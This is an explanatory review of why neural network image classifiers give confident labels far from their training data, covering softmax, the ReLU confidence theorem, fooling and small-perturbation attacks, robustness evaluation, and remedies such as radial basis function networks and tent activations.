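# Open decision regions in neural network classifiers, and attempts to close them with generative models

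## What does it mean for a classifier's decision region to be open?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a row of measurements, one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers are neural networks. Engineers train them by adjusting many numerical weights until the network's labels match the ones that people gave to a set of example inputs. Training uses only those examples, but the finished network labels every possible input. It will label television static, or an animal missing from its list, just as it labels a training picture, often with a reported probability close to 1.

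Researchers call a neural network's decision regions open when the set of inputs that get a given label extends far beyond the training examples of that label. One proposed remedy is to add a generative model, which learns what the training data look like, so that the classifier can recognise inputs unlike any of them. Some researchers also hoped that such models would protect classifiers against deliberate tampering with real images, which is a separate problem.

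### Scores, confidence and two kinds of classifier

The last layer of a neural classifier produces one number for each class, the class score or logit, and the label is the class with the highest logit. Nearly all networks turn the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(k|x) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here x is the input, k is a class, and the sum runs over all the classes. The resulting probabilities are positive and add up to 1. They depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to every logit doesn't change them. With two classes, the class with the higher logit has a probability of 0.88 if its logit is 2 higher than the other, and 0.993 if it is 5 higher. Confidence is the largest of the class probabilities. With ten classes, its lowest possible value is 0.1, which occurs when all the logits are equal.

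Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) point out in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that softmax is the correct way to read a network's outputs as label probabilities under the usual training objective. But softmax divides all the probability among the listed classes and has no "none of these" option.

A network of this kind is a discriminative classifier. It learns p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the input x, and nothing about which inputs are likely. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), how likely an input is under each class, and then picks the label by Bayes' rule:

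p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

The term p(y) is the share of class y in the data, and p(x) is the overall likelihood of the input, which a generative classifier computes by adding up p(x|y) p(y) over all the classes. A discriminative classifier has no counterpart to p(x), and much of the interest in generative classifiers comes from that quantity. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, suggested that a low p(x) could identify meaningless images and so justify discounting a confident label. They could not test the idea on photographs because the generative models of the time did not scale to them.

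### Two classes on a line

A small example makes these ideas concrete. Let each input be a single number. Class A follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred at -1, class B follows one centred at +1, both have a spread (standard deviation) of 1, and the two classes are equally common. About 95% of the examples of B then lie between -1 and 3. Bayes' rule gives

p(B|x) = 1 / (1 + exp(-2x))

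so the boundary between the classes falls at 0, and the probability of B at its own centre is 0.88.

Now suppose that the input is x = 10. What should a classifier output?

One answer is B, with near certainty. The point lies nine standard deviations from the centre of B and eleven from the centre of A, and by the formula B is about 485 million times as probable as A. Another answer is 50% for each class, on the grounds that no training example is anywhere near 10, so there is no evidence either way. A third is to decline to answer. Class B produces a value of 10 or more about once in 10¹⁹ draws, so the input very probably comes from neither class. It might come from a faulty sensor or a third class missing from the training data. The arithmetic behind the first answer is right if every input comes from A or B, and the disagreement is over whether a classifier in use may assume that.

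### What can be closed

*On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) defines the decision region of a class as the set of inputs at which its score is strictly higher than that of every other class. In the example, the region of A is everything below 0 and the region of B is everything above it. A classifier that labels every input divides the whole input space among its classes without overlap, as *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) sets out formally. A finite number of bounded sets cannot fill an unbounded space, so at least one decision region must extend to infinity, whatever the network and however well it is trained.

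Individual decision regions can be bounded. Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If the input has n dimensions, a single hidden layer of n + 1 ReLUs is enough to create one bounded region, but *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness* (2020) proves that this design can never give a region more than one bounded piece. According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), if the input has at least two dimensions and no layer is wider than the input, every decision region is either empty or unbounded. Even when a network bounds the region of one class, it assigns the space outside that region to another class.

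It therefore makes more sense to ask for closed acceptance regions than for all decision regions to be closed. An acceptance region is the set of inputs that a classifier labels as a given class with confidence above a threshold and does not reject. A reject rule is any rule by which the classifier declines to label an input. In the example, with a confidence threshold of 0.95, the acceptance region of B begins at x = 1.47 and has no upper end, so it is open. Adding a rule that rejects every input above 5 closes the region by limiting it to inputs from 1.47 to 5. The confidence threshold does not help close the region, because confidence is higher at 10 than at 1. Hein and colleagues prove that ReLU networks behave in much the same way in almost every direction.

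Classifier researchers and topologists use "closed" differently. In topology, a closed set contains its own boundary, so the half-line of all numbers from 1.47 upwards is closed, but classifier researchers would call it open because it is unbounded. *Beyond the Simplex* (2026) describes a classifier with a reference point, or prototype, for each class, and proves that the acceptance region lies inside a finite number of balls, one per class. The region is compact, meaning bounded and topologically closed, so it is closed in both senses. However, this guarantee applies to the network's internal features, and many unrelated images may produce features inside the same ball.

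The definition needs one more adjustment for images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Researchers usually rescale these limits to 0 and 1, so an image with d pixel values lies inside a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. No region inside the cube can extend to infinity, and Hein and colleagues note that their theorem about distant inputs does not directly apply there. But real pictures occupy only a tiny part of the cube. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, and almost every random choice of those values looks like static. For images, then, a region is closed if it stays near the training data and open if it includes large parts of the cube where no training picture lies.

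### Open space and open space risk

The phrase "near the training data" needs a definition. The usual one comes from open-set recognition, the study of classifiers that meet classes in use that were absent from their training. In 2013 Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, introduced the idea of open space, the part of the input space far from known data. Bendale and Boult, in *Towards Open World Recognition*, gave it a sharper form in 2015. They draw a ball of radius r around every training example of the known classes; open space is whatever lies outside all of these balls, within one very large ball that encloses everything. The risk attached to a class is then a ratio of volumes:

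open space risk = (volume of open space that gets the class's label) / (volume of all space that gets the class's label)

Suppose that the training examples of B fill the interval from -2 to 4, that r is 1, and that the enclosing "ball" runs from -100 to 100. The examples of A can be ignored because they all lie to the left of 5 and don't affect the result. Without a reject rule, everything from 0 to 100 is labeled B, and the part from 5 to 100 is open space, so the risk is 95/100, or 0.95. If the ball extends to 1,000 instead, the risk is 0.995. If a rule rejects everything above 5, the risk is 0.

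Scheirer and colleagues criticised the linear support vector machine, a common classifier at the time, which separates two classes with a flat boundary and gives each of them half of the space. In their example, a machine trained to tell dogs from frogs and birds labels a raccoon "dog" because it falls on the dog side of the boundary, however far it lies from any dog in the training set. They argue that far from all known data there is no reason to prefer one label to another (the principle of indifference), so a positive label there carries a risk, called open space risk. They propose minimising a weighted sum of this risk and the classifier's errors on known data. The errors must be included because a classifier that rejects everything has no open space risk. Bendale and Boult prove that for certain scores that fall with distance from the data, there is always a threshold at which the risk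 is zero, but they add that the classifier may then barely generalise to new examples of the classes it has learned.

The definition has weak points. It counts all volume equally, so in the space of images it mostly measures the classifier's behaviour on static, which a camera rarely produces. It also depends on the choice of r, the enclosing ball and the distance measure. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) observes that two images can be close pixel by pixel but far apart in a network's learned features. Scheirer and colleagues call their formula only one possibility. By 2020 Boult, a co-author of both definitions, no longer considered bounding the risk much of an achievement. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues, 2020),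 which he co-wrote, proves that in modern networks with normalised features, bounded inputs always give bounded features, so nearly any method can claim bounded risk. It cites evidence that overlap between the features of unknown and known classes is at least as serious a problem as unknown features that lie far from those of known classes.

Several neighbouring fields work on the same problem but test classifiers differently. In open-set recognition, the tester usually holds back some classes of a dataset and checks whether the classifier rejects them. An out-of-distribution input is any input that does not come from the training distribution, and x = 10 is effectively one. In out-of-distribution detection, the unfamiliar inputs typically come from a different dataset.

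### Two ways to mislead a classifier

Experiments in this field use a few standard collections of images:

- MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in greyscale, 28 pixels square.
- SVHN has small colour pictures of digits from house numbers, cropped from Google Street View.
- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as aeroplane, frog and truck.
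- ImageNet, in its most common version, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

A fooling input resembles no class but gets a confident label. In the best-known example from Nguyen and colleagues, a network labels white noise as a lion. They made such images with an evolutionary algorithm that began with random pixels, altered them at random, and for each class kept the image to which the network gave the highest confidence for that class. On MNIST, fewer than 50 rounds produced images that no person would read as digits but that the network labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only about 22% after 20,000 rounds, but for 45 classes the algorithm found static-like images with a confidence of 99% or more.

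A small-perturbation attack instead starts with a real input and changes it slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a change invisible to people can make a network label a photograph of a lion "library". In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed the label of an ImageNet photograph by moving each pixel value by 0.007, about one step on the 256-level scale of ordinary image files. They attribute the effect to the number of pixels. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, then moving every pixel by ε in the most harmful direction shifts the score by ε × m × n. With many thousands of pixel values, imperceptible changes add up to a large change in the score.

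On the line, the fooling input is x = 10, while a small-perturbation attack moves an input from 0.05 to -0.05 and so changes its label from B to A. Rejecting every input above 5 stops the fooling input but not the small-perturbation attack. Likewise, a classifier may give stable labels around every training example and still label static with high confidence. Hein and colleagues call the two problems "related but different". Rozsa and Boult (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness by Reducing Open Space Risk via Tent Activations*, see a closer link. A photograph of a lion that has been slightly altered so that it is labelled a library lies near the original but far from the training pictures of libraries, and so, they argue, in the open space of the library class.

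### Measuring resistance to attack

A claim that a classifier withstands small changes means little unless "small" is defined. The perturbation budget is the largest change an attacker may make, measured by a norm, which expresses the size of a change as one number. The L∞ norm (or max norm) is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended classifiers, uses an L∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, which lets every pixel value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps, and 4/255 for ImageNet. Its L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. The two CIFAR-10 budgets permit different attacks. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an L2 distance of about 1.7, well over the L2 limit, whereas changing a single pixel value by 0.5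 stays within the L2 limit but exceeds the L∞ limit. Such budgets are meant to be small enough that the true label should not change.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Checking every permitted change would take too much computation for networks of useful size, so a published figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack may lower it.

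Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the complete model, including its weights. The standard method is to compute the gradient, which gives the direction of pixel change that raises the classifier's error fastest, take a small step in that direction, bring the image back within the budget if necessary, and repeat. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the model's internals and may only be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that defenders should assume a white-box attacker, following the rule in cryptography that a system must stay secure even when its design is public.

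An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence and aimed at its weakest part. Knowing the defence helps an attacker little if they still use a standard method, and Carlini and colleagues consider tests without an adaptive attack to be "of very limited utility". Even a test that its designers call adaptive can be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen defences they tested, which came from leading conferences and nearly all of which had already undergone adaptive tests.

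Gradient masking is the most common reason for a false pass. A defence masks its gradients when it hides or scrambles the directions that attacks follow, for instance by adding randomness or a step with no usable gradient. The attack then fails although the harmful changes still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on this effect; its new attacks broke six completely and one partly. Its list of warning signs includes a black-box attack that does better than a white-box attack, which has strictly more information, and an attack that still fails on some inputs with no budget limit, since unlimited changes to an image can always change its label. Partly because of gradient masking, Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers that have no usable gradients, involve chance,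 or run an optimisation procedure on each input before labelling it. Each such defence needs its own specially built attack.

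## Why do neural networks give confident labels far from their training data?

Classifiers often give random noise a confident label. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues tested classifiers on "rubbish class" examples, their term for inputs that a person would place in none of the classes. They drew 10,000 MNIST-sized images from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5. A network of maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums, made this error on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8% on its errors. A similar network for CIFAR-10 had an error rate of 93.4%. Softmax regression, which has no hidden layers, made the error on 59.8% of the MNIST-sized images, so the problem is not confined to deep networks.

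Goodfellow and colleagues attribute both confident errors far from the training data and the success of small-perturbation attacks to linearity. A weighted sum of pixel values keeps growing as the input moves in a direction that raises it, so distant points get more extreme scores than points near the data. To show that a deep network behaves in much the same way, they moved one MNIST digit increasingly far along a single direction. The ten class scores changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range while the predictions became more extreme. In tests on noise, radial basis function networks, whose scores fade with distance from stored points, made no errors.

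A weakness of the MNIST test is that none of its 10,000 noise inputs is a valid image, because about two thirds of their values fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

### Evolved patterns

The fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues are valid images. Evolving them pixel by pixel produced a median confidence of only about 22% on ImageNet. In a different encoding, evolution alters a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates, which favours symmetry and repetition. After 5,000 rounds with this encoding, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 88.11%.

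Many of these patterns contain some distinctive feature of their class. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the repeated elements, the confidence often fell a little, which suggests that the network adds up evidence from parts regardless of how they fit together. Some patterns also fool more than one ImageNet network. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images evolved to fool GoogLeNet. Even when the outputs of three networks were averaged, evolution still found images with a confidence of at least 90% for 231 classes.

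Nguyen and colleagues suspected that discriminative training causes these confident labels. A discriminative classifier needs only the features that separate one class from the others, and it may assign a class far more space than its training examples occupy. An image in that space that is far from any boundary can then get high confidence without resembling the class. The experiments did not test this hypothesis directly.

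### The theorem on ReLU networks

Hein and colleagues later proved that a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 as the input moves away from the origin in almost every direction. Their Theorem 3.1 covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, as well as average and max pooling, if the last layer is linear and followed by a softmax.

The proof starts from what a ReLU network computes. For a given pattern of active ReLUs, which pass their input on, and inactive ones, which output zero, only additions and multiplications by fixed weights remain, so the class scores are an affine function of the input:

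f(x) = Vx + a

The matrix V has one row vₖ for each class k, and the vector a has one constant aₖ for each class. Each pattern has its own V and a. The inputs that share a pattern form a polytope, a region with flat sides that may extend to infinity. A network with N ReLUs has at most 2ᴺ patterns, so finitely many polytopes cover the whole input space.

Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it along a ray from the origin. Polytopes are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in a polytope stays inside it. A ray that leaves a polytope therefore cannot re-enter it. Since there are finitely many polytopes, the ray must stay in a single one beyond some value of α.

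In that last polytope the score of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ·x is the weighted sum of the input values with the weights in row k. Let m be the class for which this sum is largest. Its lead over another class k is

lead(k) = α(vₘ − vₖ)·x + (aₘ − aₖ)

The first term grows in proportion to α and the second stays fixed. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(fₘ) gives

p(m|αx) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−lead(k)))

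where the sum runs over all classes except m. Every lead grows without limit, so every term of the sum shrinks towards 0 and the probability of class m tends to 1.

The theorem's one condition is that no matrix V contains two identical rows. If the two leading classes had the same row, the lead of one over the other would stay constant, and they would keep sharing the probability however far the input moved. When all rows differ, a tie for the largest sum requires (vₘ − vₖ)·x to be exactly zero. This happens only in a set of directions with zero volume, which is why the theorem says "almost every direction". Hein and colleagues consider it "hardly imaginable" that an ordinarily trained network would break the condition, unless its output were constant in that region. They also note that nobody knows how to make a network break it on purpose in all the regions that extend to infinity.

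### The theorem on a line

A network with two ReLUs can separate classes A and B in the example if the score of B is 2max(0, x) and the score of A is 2max(0, −x). Its two polytopes are the half-lines to the left and right of 0. On the right, the score of B rises with a slope of 2 while that of A stays at 0, so the rows of V are 0 and 2 and the condition holds. B leads by 2x there, so the confidence is 0.88 at x = 1, the centre of B, and about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ at x = 10.

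These are exactly the probabilities that Bayes' rule gave for two bell curves of equal spread. But a ReLU network can be just as certain when the data do not justify it. Suppose the spread of B is 0.5 instead of 1. Bayes' rule then gives the label B only between about 0.17 and 3.16. The label is A further right, because A's wider curve falls off more slowly, and at x = 10 A is overwhelmingly more probable. Fewer than one input in 50,000 lies above 3.16, so a training set of a few thousand examples will almost certainly contain none. If B's score is rising relative to A's at the rightmost training example and no ReLU switches on or off beyond it, the difference between the scores keeps growing in a straight line, and the network labels 10 as B with near certainty.

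Dividing all the scores by a constant T, the temperature, before applying the softmax is a common remedy for overconfidence, but it cannot prevent confident labels far from the training data. The leads still grow in proportion to α, so the input only has to go T times as far to reach the same confidence. With T = 10, the confidence at x = 10 falls to 0.88, but at x = 100 it is back at 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹. This temperature also lowers the confidence at the centre of B to 0.55. Rejecting inputs whose confidence is below a threshold fails for the same reason.

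### How far is far?

The theorem doesn't give the distance at which confidence becomes high, so Hein and colleagues measured it. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and residual networks on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. They trained all four with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that by itself reduces overconfidence. They then took 10,000 images of uniform random noise and found the smallest factor by which they had to multiply each one to reach a confidence of 99.9%.

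| Training set | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Share of scaled noise above 95% confidence after clipping | Mean confidence on test images | Mean confidence on smoothed noise | Mean confidence on optimised noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% | 0.991 | 0.463 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% | 0.980 | 0.720 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% | 0.949 | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.751 | 0.614 | 1.000 |

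On MNIST, multiplying the brightness of noise by only 1.5 is enough to get a confident label. Most of the scaled inputs have pixel values outside the valid range, so Hein and colleagues also tested them after clipping the values to between 0 and 1. The networks' confidence was still above 95% on nearly all of them. But at the median scaling factor for SVHN, clipping sets about 96% of the pixel values to 1, so those images are almost white and provide little evidence about noise in general.

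The last two columns come from another experiment, in which half the noise images were uniform noise and half were training images with their pixels shuffled. Hein and colleagues blurred both kinds and rescaled them to the range from 0 to 1. To optimise an image, they followed the gradient towards higher confidence for 200 steps, changing each pixel value by at most 0.3. The optimised images still look like noise, but every network's mean confidence on them was 1.000.

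For MNIST, the difference between the two kinds of noise is especially large. A randomly chosen digit has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen ordinary noise image 99.8% of the time, so a simple confidence threshold would catch almost all the ordinary noise. For optimised noise, the figure is 3.1%. Nearly every noise image has a confident region close to it, even though the average confidence on ordinary noise is low. The networks were also fairly confident about real pictures from the wrong dataset. The one trained on CIFAR-10 had a mean confidence of 0.800 on the house numbers of SVHN. The training fix that Hein and colleagues propose lowers many of these confidences, but the theorem still applies to networks trained with it.

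### Why unfamiliar inputs often get less confidence

Confidence does not always rise with unfamiliarity, so it can help detect strange inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions usually become more cautious as inputs become less like the training data. They trained convolutional networks on images and a transformer on product reviews, using eight datasets, and tested them on shifted data such as corrupted photographs, sketches and unfamiliar subtypes of the known classes. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The better it could tell them apart, the closer the main network's predictions came to the constant prediction that minimises the training loss. For a classifier, this constant prediction is the share of each class in the training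 data. On CIFAR-10 it is 10% for every class, the lowest possible confidence.

Kang and colleagues argue that training tunes each layer to the few directions in which the features of the training data lie. Features of unfamiliar inputs overlap less with these directions, so they shrink from layer to layer. The final output then depends mostly on the biases, the constants that the network adds at each layer. In the trained networks that Kang and colleagues examined, the biases alone gave nearly the best constant answer.

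This result and Theorem 3.1 can both hold for the same network because they concern different kinds of distance. Kang and colleagues limit inputs to a length of at most 1 in their mathematical analysis, whereas Hein and colleagues let the length grow without limit. In a ReLU network without biases, which most of Kang and colleagues' analysis covers, multiplying the input by 100 multiplies every score by 100. An unfamiliar image may therefore get small scores and low confidence, while a scaled-up copy of it can still get a confidence close to 1.

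Confidence also does not always fall all the way to that of the best constant answer. The CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had a mean confidence of 0.825 on smoothed noise, far above the 0.1 that the best constant answer would give. Kang and colleagues report that adversarial inputs do not follow the pattern of falling confidence. Their evidence concerns the average input of a shifted dataset, but an open acceptance region needs only a large set of confident points somewhere far from the data. A search can find such points even when the average input gets low confidence.

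### Networks that the theorem does not cover

Theorem 3.1 depends on scores that grow without limit. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) prove that confidence can tend to 1 along a ray only if one class's score exceeds every other class's score by an amount that grows without limit. Several common designs prevent this. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the mean of a single input's features at some layer and divides by their standard deviation. Making all the features 100 times larger then changes nothing, and Rashid and colleagues conclude that the scores stay bounded. Batch normalisation does not bound the scores, because a trained network rescales features by averages fixed during training, so a huge input still produces huge features.

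Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, reach a similar result for networks that predict a number instead of a class. They study infinitely wide networks trained to convergence by gradient descent. Without layer normalisation, there is always a training set that makes the network's average output over random starting weights grow without bound. A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps that average bounded for every training set. They also trained small ReLU networks on one-dimensional curves. Outside the training range, the plain networks continued the local trend in a straight line, while those with layer normalisation soon levelled off.

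But bounded scores can still produce near certainty. With 1,000 classes, a lead of 11.5 over each of the others is enough for a confidence of 99%. If the example on the line uses tanh, a saturating function that levels off at −1 and 1, instead of ReLUs, the scores can be 5tanh(x) for B and −5tanh(x) for A. The lead of B then never exceeds 10, so its confidence never reaches 0.99996, and the conclusion of the theorem fails. Yet with a threshold of 0.95, the acceptance region of B runs from x = 0.30 to infinity, so it is still open.

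Vision transformers also fall outside the theorem. Their scores are not piecewise affine, because they use layer normalisation and their attention layers multiply together quantities computed from the input. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, tested whether this protects them by comparing the vision transformer ViT-B/16 with AlexNet and ResNet-50, two convolutional networks that the theorem covers. Their own attack starts from a black image, changes one randomly chosen colour value of one pixel to a random new value, keeps the change if the confidence in the target class rises, and repeats this 50,000 times. All the images stay within the valid range.

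The vision transformer was the easiest to fool. The attack succeeded for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with a median confidence of 99.6%, and it changed less than 4% of the image. The median was 98.0% for ResNet-50 and 96.9% for AlexNet. For some classes the attack did badly on these two models, which lowered their mean confidences to about 80% and 75%, compared with 99.4% for the transformer.

Gupta and colleagues also reran the original pixel-by-pixel evolution. With as many queries per class as Nguyen and colleagues had used, the median confidence was 26% on AlexNet, 29% on ResNet-50 and 95% on the transformer. With about six times as many, AlexNet's median rose to 99.9%, so the low figure from 2014 was largely a result of stopping the search early. The three networks differ in many ways, so testing one transformer can't show whether attention or layer normalisation caused the difference.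 The comparison does show that a network outside the theorem can still give confident labels within the range of real images.

The evidence on image-text models is older and less direct. CLIP, a widely used one, turns an image and a caption into two lists of numbers and scores the match by the cosine of the angle between them, which is at most 1. Good matches typically score about 0.3. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, used gradients to create a single unrecognisable image that scored about 0.54 on the titles of ten famous paintings, while the paintings themselves scored between 0.27 and 0.33. Another such image, made to match 25 ImageNet classes, scored higher than 99.92% of the real validation images of those classes and, on average, higher than 87.3% of the real images in the other 975 classes. More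 natural-looking images made by a related method also fooled the newer models BLIP and SigLIP.

Freiberger and colleagues trace the weakness to a gap between the lists of numbers CLIP produces for images and those it produces for text. CLIP never aligns real photographs perfectly with their captions, so artificial images can match the captions better than any photograph does. However, these match scores are not confidences. If a softmax divided the probability among ten titles that an image matched equally well, each would get only about 10%. Such an image could rank at the top of image search results, but it would not be a fooling input for a classifier that chooses among those ten titles. There seem to be no comparable tests of the image-text models released in 2025 and 2026.

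## Can the regions be closed by changing the network or its training?

Theorem 3.1 depends on scores that grow without limit, so one remedy is a network whose scores shrink far from the data. Other methods keep the ReLUs and either add a class for unfamiliar inputs or train the network to give low-confidence predictions on noise. None of these methods needs a model of how likely each input is. Several provably limit confidence far from the data, but there is little good evidence that they resist small-perturbation attacks.

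### Scores that fade with distance

A radial basis function (RBF) network stores a set of points, called centres, and responds to an input according to its distance from each of them. In the version that Hein and colleagues analyse, every training example xₗ is a centre, and the score of class k is

fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

Training sets the weights αₖₗ, ‖x − xₗ‖ is the straight-line distance from x to the centre xₗ, and γ controls how quickly the response fades with that distance. Far from all the centres, every term is close to zero, so the scores are nearly equal and softmax gives each of the K classes a probability of about 1/K.

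Their Theorem 3.2 gives a sufficient distance. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest centre. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights over all the centres, and let α be the largest of these sums. If

r² ≥ (1/γ) log(α / log(1 + Kε))

then every class probability lies within ε of 1/K. The proof is short. No centre is closer than r, so two class scores can differ by at most α exp(−γr²). The condition on r makes this difference no larger than log(1 + Kε), and softmax turns such a small difference into probabilities within ε of 1/K.

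For the example on the line, one centre per class is enough. Let the score of B be 2exp(−(x − 1)²) and that of A be 2exp(−(x + 1)²). The confidence is 0.88 at x = 1, as before, but 0.5 at x = 10. With γ = 1, α = 4 and ε = 0.01, the theorem requires a distance of 2.3, so both probabilities lie between 0.49 and 0.51 beyond x = 3.3. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the acceptance region of B is closed, running from 0.52 to 1.60, but it contains only about 41% of the examples of B. A smaller γ would include more of them but extend the region further from the data. The boundary between the classes is still at 0, so moving an input from 0.05 to −0.05 still changes its label.

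Single-layer RBF networks do poorly on complex problems, and stacking several layers can undo the guarantee. Khanna, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that ordinary training tends to leave one class without any centres until the last layers. Suppose a two-layer network classifies points on the line, and its first layer has a single centre at −1 and outputs exp(−(x + 1)²). The middle of class A gives an output of 1 and the middle of class B gives 0.02, so the second layer can classify well with centres at 1 for A and 0 for B. But the input x = 10 also gives an output of almost exactly 0, so the network labels it B with nearly full confidence.

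The repair by Khanna and colleagues, the "depression mechanism", passes an extra number from layer to layer. The number starts at 1. Each layer multiplies it by the strongest response among that layer's centres, and the next layer scales its responses by the result. A small recovery factor lets the number rise back towards 1. If an input is far from every centre in one layer, the responses to it then stay near zero in all later layers. In the first trials, training produced at least one centre per layer so wide that it responded to everything, which disabled the mechanism. Khanna and colleagues therefore added a penalty on wide centres. They also replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no probability for each class, so that all the probabilities can be near zero at once.

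The resulting networks detect out-of-distribution inputs about as well as commonly used methods. But when they are built on top of a pretrained network such as CLIP, they close regions only in its feature space, so they still accept an unfamiliar image if its features fall near a centre.

*Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) handles such images with a reject rule on the features of a frozen network. The rule accepts an input as a member of a class only if its features lie within the range of that class's training examples, no competing class fits them about as well, and the nearest training examples mostly belong to the class. It also checks how well the class is separated from the others. The rule takes the minimum of these measures, so one severe failure is enough to reject the input.

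### Tent activations

Rozsa and Boult apply the idea of a fading response to each unit inside an otherwise ordinary network. They replace the ReLU with a tent activation:

f(z) = max(0, δ − |z|)

Here z is the unit's weighted sum. The response peaks at z = 0 and is zero when z is more than δ from 0. Training adjusts δ, and a penalty on large δ keeps the range of z that produces a response narrow.

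Rozsa and Boult treat each unit as a weak classifier that recognises the values of z to which it responds. Under their Theorem 1, activations that never decrease, such as the ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh, have unbounded open space risk because the response continues forever beyond the largest value seen in training. Under Theorem 2, a tent activation keeps the risk bounded. Both theorems concern one unit and the single number it receives, and they do not extend to the labels assigned by the whole network. For example, suppose that on the line the score of A is a single tent, 2max(0, 2 − |x + 1|), and the score of B is a constant 2. The confidence is 0.88 at both centres, and the boundary between them is at 0. At x = 10 the tent outputs 0, so the score of B is still higher by 2 and the confidence is still 0.88. The acceptance region of B at a threshold of 0.8 is therefore open, although the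 network's only unit has bounded risk.

The more striking claim is that tents protect against small-perturbation attacks. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of about 8/255, a large network with tents was 85.3% accurate on clean images and 84.6% accurate under projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack that takes many small steps. A network trained on perturbed images (adversarial training) was 51.6% accurate under PGD. Averaged over six attacks, accuracy was 73.5% with tents and 41.8% with adversarial training.

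There are good reasons to doubt these figures. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as a single-step attack with the same budget, but the single-step attack did slightly better, lowering the accuracy to 83.6%. Images made to fool an ordinary network and then shown to the tent network lowered it further, to 82.5%. The gap between transferred and direct attacks is much wider on MNIST, where single-step images made on another network cut the accuracy to 73.9%, while the same attack aimed directly at the tent network left it at 87.6%. A black-box attack that beats a white-box attack is a standard warning sign of gradient masking. Tents make masking likely, because a unit whose sum falls outside its tent has a gradient of zero.

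An average over attacks also overstates a defence's strength, since an attacker needs only one attack that works. The weakest result on CIFAR-10 was 23.7%, under an L2 attack that looks for the smallest successful change and has no fixed budget. Rozsa and Boult note that its changes to the images were quite visible, so this figure does not measure robust accuracy within a small budget either. They ran all the attacks with standard software, mostly at its default settings, and designed no adaptive attack against the tents.

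### How wide must the network be?

A network whose activation functions always increase can enclose a class only if it is wide enough. *Geometry and Topology of Deep Neural Networks’ Decision Boundaries* (Liu, 2020) proves that, in a fully connected network with two classes, the last hidden layer must be wider than the input and every other hidden layer must be at least as wide as the input.

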